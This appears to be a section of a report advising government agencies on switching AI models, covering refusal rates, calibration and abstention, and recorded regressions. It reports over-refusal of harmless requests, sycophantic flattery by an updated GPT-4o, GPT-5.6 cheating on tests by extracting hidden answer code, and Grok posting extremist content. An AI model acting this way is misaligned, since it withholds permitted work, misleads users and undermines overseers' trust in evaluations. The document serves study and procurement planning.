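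In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 political and social topics. The models refused between 1.2% and 3.9% of the time. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, while DeepSeek often refused topics that are sensitive in China. Refusals also changed without announcement. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel, and in September GPT-5 began refusing some passages about medication abortion. An agency could see changes like these even if it keeps the same model.

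Models refuse harmless questions more often when the questions are designed to be borderline. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused an average of 13.3% of harmless questions on sensitive history and politics, but 3.3% of those on illegal activities.

### Languages other than English

An embassy can't assume that a model will refuse the same requests in the local language as in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on national security questions. Closed models, which only their vendors can modify, refused 7.0% of harmless questions in English and 11.3% in Korean. When the Korean questions also referred to Korean places and institutions, the rate rose to 14.7%. For open models, the rates were 4.6%, 5.9% and 7.9%.

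Closed models complied with short, plainly harmful requests less often in Korean than in English, by 4.5 percentage points on average, while open models from outside Korea complied more often, by 6.0 points. If an embassy in Seoul replaced a closed model with an open one after testing only in English, it could miss a rise in unwanted compliance. GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu, more than four times its overall rate, though that was only eight questions out of 400.

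### Whether a model might stop during an operation

Michael worried that Claude might detect what operators were doing in the middle of a mission and stop working. He has linked this concern to the US raid in January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir afterwards whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened for the next fight".

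*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael had already put a more extreme case to Amodei in December 2025. He asked whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them.

A company withholding permission is a different danger from a model declining a request or a filter blocking it. A contract that allowed all lawful uses would provide the company's permission, but Claude's training or Anthropic's filters could still stop a lawful request unless Anthropic changed them too.

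Michael has described hypothetical failures, and nobody has publicly reported a case of Claude refusing during a military operation. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that the military was using Claude in major operations with no known reports of problems. This is weak reassurance, since the military might keep such a failure secret.

Better evidence comes from a private company. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by AI agents. It needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but model vendors' filters blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models involved were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the analysis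 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own computers.

A model can also stop partway through a task. Saebo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens before refusing, and GPT-5.6 Terra about 367,000. GPT-6 Astra refused immediately in nearly every case, which gives the user time to try something else. Michael's worry is therefore realistic, but it also applies to OpenAI's models, which refused more of the veterans' questions than Claude did. The evidence is stronger for having a tested alternative from another vendor than for removing Claude in particular.

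Anthropic replied that it set its limits because the models are unpredictable. Amodei wrote that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". People familiar with the talks told Defense One that company executives said they could not guarantee their models would behave safely in such weapons without meaningful human supervision.

The company gave reasons but no test results in these public statements, though some independent evidence supports them. The best models that Johns and colleagues tested still got about one in twenty questions wrong on military law and ethics, even with the right answer in front of them. Newer models may do better, and an exam differs from combat, but an error rate like that would be alarming in a weapon that chose its own targets.

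A model's unreliability is a good argument for human supervision. It does not settle whether the vendor or the military should set the rules, since the Pentagon could accept everything Anthropic says about the technology and still want to write the rules itself. It does not show that the model's refusals are a good safeguard either, because an unpredictable model may also refuse at the wrong moment.

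### When the successor complies more

A new model that refuses less helps an agency get more work done. Security staff can analyse an attack without changing models halfway through, and scientists spend less time rewording ordinary questions. In an emergency, fewer refusals could matter more than any difference in average accuracy.

The agency also loses a check on misuse. The new model may carry out requests that the old one would have refused, whether they come from an employee with bad intentions, an intruder with a stolen password, or an honest employee who hasn't realised that the request breaks the rules. The loss is greatest for public chatbots, which anyone can use, and for agents, which can act on a bad instruction before anybody reads it.

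How much protection the agency loses depends on how well the old model's refusals worked. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which a model or its filter refused a task after the model had saved a working attack or demonstration. These refusals gave no protection because the user could open the saved file.

An agency can replace some of this protection with its own controls, such as limits on who may use the model, logs of users' requests, and human approval before an agent acts. It would need these controls even more if a draft federal contract term that forbids refusals took effect. Hugging Face recommends that organizations have a capable model ready on their own computers before an emergency. Such a model would probably help an intruder as readily as it would help the security team, so the agency should restrict access to the few people who need it.

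## Confidence, calibration and declining to answer

Few offices can check every answer a model gives. One option is to have the model state how confident it is and to review only the doubtful answers. This depends on calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses an old example from weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

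A model can also abstain, which means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. An abstention differs from a refusal because the model lacks the answer rather than withholding it. A replacement model can be calibrated differently from the old one and can abstain more or less often.

### How a threshold stops working

Imagine an office that asks a model 1,000 questions a month. It accepts any answer marked at least 90% confident without review, and staff check the rest. The old model and its successor each answer 800 questions correctly.

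| | Old model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Answers marked at least 90% confident | 500 | 800 |
| Share of marked answers that are right | 95% | 85% |
| Errors accepted without review | 25 | 120 |
| Answers that staff check | 500 | 200 |
| Errors among the answers that staff check | 175 | 80 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but nearly five times as many errors get through, so the threshold no longer protects the office. The staff may not notice, because the successor looks like an improvement to them. They have 300 fewer answers to check and find 80 mistakes instead of 175.

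### Two measures of calibration

To measure calibration, engineers sort answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here b is a bin, n_b is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. Accuracy_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and confidence_b is the average confidence the model stated for them. The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap counts, and Σ adds up the results for all the bins. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

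Suppose the old model gives 95% confidence for each of its 500 marked answers and 65% for the others. It gets those shares right, so its ECE is 0. The successor gives 95% confidence for each of its 800 marked answers but gets only 85% of them right. It gives 60% for the other 200 and gets 120 of them right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.08.

A low ECE isn't enough, though. A model that stated 80% for all 1,000 answers would also have an ECE of 0, but the office couldn't tell which answers to check. The Brier score, which forecasters have used for decades, takes this into account by scoring each answer separately:

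Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

In this formula, p_i is the stated confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The old model scores 0.138, the successor 0.158, and the model that always states 80% scores 0.160. The successor's stated confidence is therefore barely more useful than giving every answer the same confidence.

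### Confidence in words, probabilities and repeated answers

An agency can most easily see a model's confidence when the model states it, either as a number or as a phrase such as "very likely". US intelligence agencies' analytic standards define "very likely" as a probability of 80% to 95%, but a model may use the phrase for something less certain, and its successor may use it differently again. US procurement rules call for models that acknowledge uncertainty, but a model could do this by adding the same warning to every answer, which would not help staff judge which answers are less certain.

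A model also calculates a probability for each token it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter B directly measures its confidence in B. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that these probabilities closely matched the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and matched it less closely afterwards. The probabilities are harder to interpret for longer answers because a model can phrase the same fact in many ways.

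Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities. Engineers see them only if the vendor's interface returns them or if the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers. So an application that relies on them may lose them when the agency changes vendors.

Any agency can measure how well a model's answers agree by asking the same question several times, though it pays for every request. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong, although they had told it to answer only if it knew. Comparing the answers would show that the model was guessing. But repeating a question does not expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. When they asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it always answered 2 or 3, although there is only one.

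Many mistakes are less consistent than that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four similar ones. The best five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed on every repeated attempt and related prompt, the average fell to 85.8%. Yet these models succeeded at least once in every family, so asking again in slightly different words would often have exposed a mistake. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so an agency that works only with text might see fewer mistakes.

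*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for keeping an answer when its repeated attempts agree and for dropping it when they don't. An agency usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, but its engineers can apply the same rule in their own software.

### Why models learn to guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of training.

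In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It learns facts that follow patterns, such as spelling, well. Other facts are arbitrary, such as the birthday of someone who is not famous. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors. Much of what government staff look up is similarly arbitrary, such as the fee for an unusual permit.

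Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks don't reward it. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. A vendor that wants high scores therefore has a reason to train its models to guess.

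Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model does best by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and abstaining otherwise. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty for each error is nine points. If the two models in the office example abstained on every answer they had not marked, the old model would score 475 − 9 × 25, or 250, and the successor 680 − 9 × 120, or −400.

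Real models can differ just as much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than the newer model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers because it rarely declines to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, declined to attempt questions more often than GPT-4o mini did.

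Human ratings are probably another cause, alongside benchmarks. Raters tend to prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), so training on their ratings can reward a fabrication over an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues counter that a model could avoid hallucinations by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model would be of little use to most offices, but it shows that a vendor can reduce hallucinations by letting a model decline to answer more often.

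OpenAI's account of the incentives is convincing, but it puts much of the responsibility on benchmarks that the whole industry shares. Vendors evidently have some choice in how much their models guess, since OpenAI reduced wrong answers from 75% to 26% between two of its own models while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual test that penalises errors and lets models abstain without penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Each question has a short, exact answer that usually only an expert would know. Models cannot search for it, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model then grades each response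 as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The test reports two main figures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, when it could have abstained, to half of the questions it failed to get fully right. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

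The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which both use a harder set of questions introduced in October 2026. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published scores, and rounding causes small mismatches.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
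| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was also 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers. An office that checks every answer might prefer Fable because it supplies more correct ones, while an office that checks little would be safer with Argon. If each error subtracted nine points instead of one, Argon would score about 29 and Fable about −130, although Fable might decline to answer more often if its instructions stated that penalty.

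An upgrade from the same vendor can increase or reduce a model's wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis' overall index and answered more of the factual questions correctly. But its wrong answers also rose from roughly 20 to 45 per 1,000 questions, which is a regression for anyone who had relied on Argon to abstain. OpenAI's upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra lowered the hallucination rate on the older questions from 92% to 51% and raised accuracy by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

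A vendor's reputation for caution does not last long either. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers right. GPT-5 got 39% right, but its hallucination rate was 81%. According to Artificial Analysis, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, by spring 2026, and Google's models had the lowest by October. An agency that chose a vendor for its caution a year ago would need to check again.

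Overall rankings barely reflect these differences. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding hallucinations 5% of the weight in its main index. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 on that index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 and GPT-6 Astra scores 57. If Opus 5.5 cut its hallucination rate from 50% to Carbon's 11%, its overall score would rise by only about two points.

Vendors also publish their own figures, which can be hard to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the hallucination rate in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it was published. OpenAI also lowered the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said the fixes were meant to give its best estimate of the performance available to users. The 2% rate does not necessarily contradict Artificial Analysis' 51%, because Artificial Analysis uses difficult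 questions and leaves correct answers out of the calculation. An agency comparing vendors should ask how each one defines the rate.

AA-Omniscience has limits. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the original test. The original grader was a Google model, which could favour Google's other models, but Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed best with human graders, and short factual answers leave little room for favouritism. The test measures whether models abstain, but not whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Many government chatbots search documents, which models can't do in AA-Omniscience. Searching usually reduces hallucinations, but a model that has learned to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing.

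### Resetting the threshold for a successor

An agency can set a new threshold with its own data. Engineers give the successor past questions with known correct answers and record its stated confidence in each response. They then look for the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers contain few enough errors.

In the office example, suppose the successor stated 99% confidence for 400 of its marked answers and got 96% of those right. It stated between 90% and 98% for the other 400 and got only 74% right. Raising the threshold to 99% would make the office safe again by cutting the errors let through from 120 to 16, but staff would have to check 600 answers a month, 100 more than with the old model.

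The amount of data depends on how precisely the office needs to know the error rate. For a reasonably large random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about:

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) ÷ n)

Here e is the error rate among accepted answers and n is the number of accepted answers that staff have checked. If the error rate is about 5%, staff need to check about 460 accepted answers to measure it to within two percentage points, and about 1,800 to measure it to within one. If the successor marks only half its answers as confident enough, the office needs twice as many questions as accepted answers. Noticing a serious problem takes far less data. In a sample of 100 accepted answers, the successor in the example would make about 15 errors where the office expected five.

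Engineers should choose the threshold on one set of questions and check it on another. If they try many thresholds on the same small set and keep the best, its score on that set will be partly due to luck.

Sometimes no threshold works. If the successor states 95% confidence for all 800 of its marked answers, the office can only accept all of them or none. Engineers could correct the calibration by treating "95%" as 85%, but they still couldn't tell the good answers from the bad. The office would then need another signal, such as agreement among repeated answers, or a different model. It could also use the system prompt to tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking whether a model follows such instructions by comparing its accuracy and errors at several thresholds.

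A threshold that works at first can stop working later if the questions change, the vendor updates the model, or a router sends some requests to a different one. Good average results can also hide poor performance on one subject. A successor with older information, like the one StateChat received, may be reliable on established procedures but overconfident about last month's events. The office can catch some of these problems by having staff check a random sample of accepted answers every week, including some from each important subject.

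Calibration is hardest to check for forecasts. An intelligence analyst may ask how likely a government is to fall by spring, and nobody can check the answer until then. Old forecasting questions are a poor test if their outcomes came before the successor's knowledge cut-off, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. The agency needs questions whose outcomes came after the cut-off, and for a recent model there may be only a few months of them. Until the agency has enough, analysts should review the successor's forecasts regardless of their stated confidence.

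## Recorded regressions after model changes

An office that tunes its prompts and sets a confidence threshold is relying on the model's behavior to stay the same. Researchers and vendors have documented several cases in which that behavior changed. In some, the vendor had introduced new weights, and in others it had changed the model's instructions or filters. Sometimes the model was unchanged and the fault lay in the serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers. Buyers can detect some of these changes much more easily than others.

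### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known measurements are in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT, on the same prompts. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
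| Told prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Solved a number-counting puzzle | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was gone | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 got much worse at the two number tasks, while GPT-3.5 got better. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 followed it, writing an average of about 638 characters for each prime-number question, and the instruction raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, it usually answered only yes or no, and the instruction made almost no difference. An agency with that instruction in its system prompt would have lost the benefit without seeing an error message.

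The code results have a different explanation. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which display well in a chat window but prevent the code from running. With the marks removed, its code was better than the March version's, but an application that ran the output unchanged would still have failed nine times out of ten.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behaviour, not the loss of ability that many people took it to prove. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers, so "yes" was always the right answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", with neither really working out the answer. They also objected that the study had penalised the extra text around the code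 without checking whether the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers and the second set of code results. GPT-4's accuracy on the number questions still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which seems to contradict the critics. The two teams probably got different results because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even. A model that recognised the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version called nearly all the numbers composite, so it no longer separated even the easy composites from the primes.

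The critics were right that none of this proves a loss of ability. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse overall. But Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that a change in behaviour can break a customer's application just as a loss of ability can. A benefits office's application could fail even if the model could still do the job with a different prompt.

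The study also shows that many answers can change while average accuracy changes little. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some of the changes were corrections. The figures imply that between 4% and 8% of the questions were negative flips, meaning that the old version got them right and the new one got them wrong. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by less than one point while 27.9% of the answers changed, so as many as 14% of the questions could have been negative flips.

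Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between its March and June versions, far more than chance variation would explain. When they gave the same survey to each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's.

In 2023 customers could at least choose between dated versions, but a model name without a date may point to whichever version the vendor currently prefers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also criticises both this study and the 2023 one for not stating how small a change their methods could detect.

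### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

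Before launch, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add such a test, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected few people to notice.

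Agencies often run pilots in which staff say which of two models they prefer. Such a pilot might well have favoured the faulty GPT-4o, since people tend to like agreement. Questions in which the user states a mistaken belief would have been a better test, provided the agency had kept the old model's answers for comparison.

### Upgrades that improved some things and worsened others

A new version of a model often improves on the old one. In the 2023 study, a ready-made agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia answered 1.2% of questions correctly in March and 37.8% in June, mainly because the March version did not follow the format the software expected. A well-known prompt for getting around GPT-4's safety training also became less effective, working on 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June.

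Later upgrades have also brought gains. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default that spring, hallucinated 52.5% less on high-stakes prompts. That figure is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after tests of 2023.

GPT-5.6, the next generation, was more capable but had some new faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR cautions that the prompts used in a test can affect how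 often a model cheats. OpenAI, which had the right to review METR's post before publication, approved the finding.

METR published its findings on 26 June, two weeks before federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise received the model. An agency could therefore have learned of this risk without running its own tests, and could have limited what the model's agents were allowed to do.

The same release tightened the cybersecurity filters, and OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that this causes friction for legitimate users. An agency's security team could have found out how much friction to expect by submitting a few dozen of its past requests. Filter changes are harder to identify when no new model comes with them. When GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages about Israel in August 2025, customers could see the refusals but had no direct way to tell whether OpenAI had changed a filter or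 the model.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Changing a model's instructions takes minutes and can alter its behaviour as much as new training. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update accidentally restored old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one of them, which described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, the update also made Grok draw on X users' posts, including extremist ones.

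After an update, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's public replies on the evening of 8 July, but people could still use it privately. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said it had removed the old code and restructured the entire system, and it published the new system prompt.

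Elon Musk, who owns xAI, gave a different explanation on 9 July, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative, he said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt and blamed "garbage" in the foundation model. These accounts are compatible if the restored instructions brought out a tendency that Grok had already learned in training.

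xAI won its Pentagon contract that same month. An agency that builds its own application on Grok writes its own system prompt, so it would have received anything Grok had learned in training but not the instructions for X. The agency can find out whether the same tendency appears in its application only by testing the model with its own prompt.

### Claude's serving faults in 2025

In 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that every server loaded the same unchanging file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," Clinton wrote, as quoted by Willison (2024).

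InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that Anthropic found in its serving software in 2025. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the second, misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for between three and nine days. The third, a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip), affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* adds that some users received odd characters or broken code.

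The routing fault lasted longest, from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic says users' reports helped it find the faults, and admits that its own staff took too long to notice them. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The company promised more sensitive tests, more quality testing across its systems, and better tools for investigating complaints. It denied ever lowering quality because of heavy demand.

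A vendor's promise to keep a model's weights fixed, such as Microsoft's to Azure Government customers, therefore doesn't rule out a regression. Faults like these are also easy to miss. If an agency had sent 20 test questions to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, the chance that the routing fault would have affected at least one was about 97%. If the fault affected only 1% of requests, as it may have done earlier in August, the chance was about 18%. Even the answer to an affected question might have looked normal.

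Vendors' notices can help an agency decide when to check. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident for "degraded performance" of GPT-6.1 Sol in three of its developer interfaces. In the first notice in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), OpenAI said only that it was investigating a potential issue. A customer could not tell from the notice whether answers were wrong or just slow, but would have known which day's work to recheck.

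### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the tool seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. A message in the tool explained the change, but most users left the new default in place. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April after users complained.

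The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money by deleting the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and picked odd tools. OpenAI had a similar problem with the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Anthropic fixed its bug on 10 April. It believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster, so an agency paying by the token might have noticed a higher bill before it noticed the drop in quality.

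On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. A broader set of tests later showed that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

Anthropic's staff missed the problems partly because many of them used versions of the tool that differed from the public one. InfoQ (2026) adds that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and that the original tests were too narrow to catch the 3% drop. Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version, test every system prompt change on each model, and introduce risky changes gradually.

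Stella Laurenzo, a Claude user, produced better evidence than most by analysing 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from studying code before editing it to editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. The analysis was possible because the session files still existed. An agency that keeps similar logs could look for the same kind of shift, even if it never wrote a test for it.

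None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, which customers' own software uses to reach the model. Claude could therefore have performed normally in an agency's chatbot built on the API but worse in its programmers' tools during the same week.

### What a buyer could have detected

| Incident | Cause | A buyer's best chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | New weights | Run existing prompts on the new version before switching |
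| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New weights | Ask questions that contain mistaken beliefs and compare with saved answers |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | New weights and stricter filters | Read the published findings and retry past security requests |
| Grok, July 2025 | Changed instructions | Monitor replies, since the change came without warning |
| Claude Code, limit on length | Changed instructions | Poor, because the measured drop was so small |
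| Claude Code, lower effort | Changed default setting | Read the notice in the tool |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Faulty software around the model | Examine session logs and token use |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | Faulty serving software | Repeat the same questions often, on the host the agency uses |

Buyers have the best chance of catching a regression when the model has new weights and the vendor offers the old and new versions side by side, because they can test the new version before anyone depends on it. When a vendor changes a live service, customers can only detect a regression afterwards, and they need earlier results to compare with.

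A customer can tell from even a vague announcement when to repeat its tests. On 12 July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex programming tool, said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that the company was introducing changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient and would share the exact impact later. Sottiaux promised that customers would use up less of their allowance, but did not mention the quality of the answers in the post. The change may well have been harmless, but a careful customer would have wanted to check.

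The regressions in the table were probably harder to detect than they look. Anyone who knows about the GPT-4o incident can now write a test for flattery, but OpenAI launched without one even though it had discussed the risk for some time. An agency will likely also lack a test for the next unexpected fault. Saved logs help because staff can search them for problems that nobody anticipated when the agency chose the model.

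### Regressions inside government

The public knows about most of these incidents because users complained openly and the vendors investigated. That is less likely with a government system. An analyst on a classified network cannot post a bad answer online, and the vendor may have no access to the logs. An agency that finds a regression may also prefer not to publicise it, especially if the details would reveal how it uses the model.

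Some agencies may be unable to measure a regression. Any civilian agency that had not saved Claude's answers to a fixed set of questions before the February 2026 order could not compare them with the new model's answers, unless it later regained access to the same version of Claude. StateChat's users could have reported individual mistakes by GPT-4.1, but without Claude's answers nobody could tell whether such mistakes had become more common.

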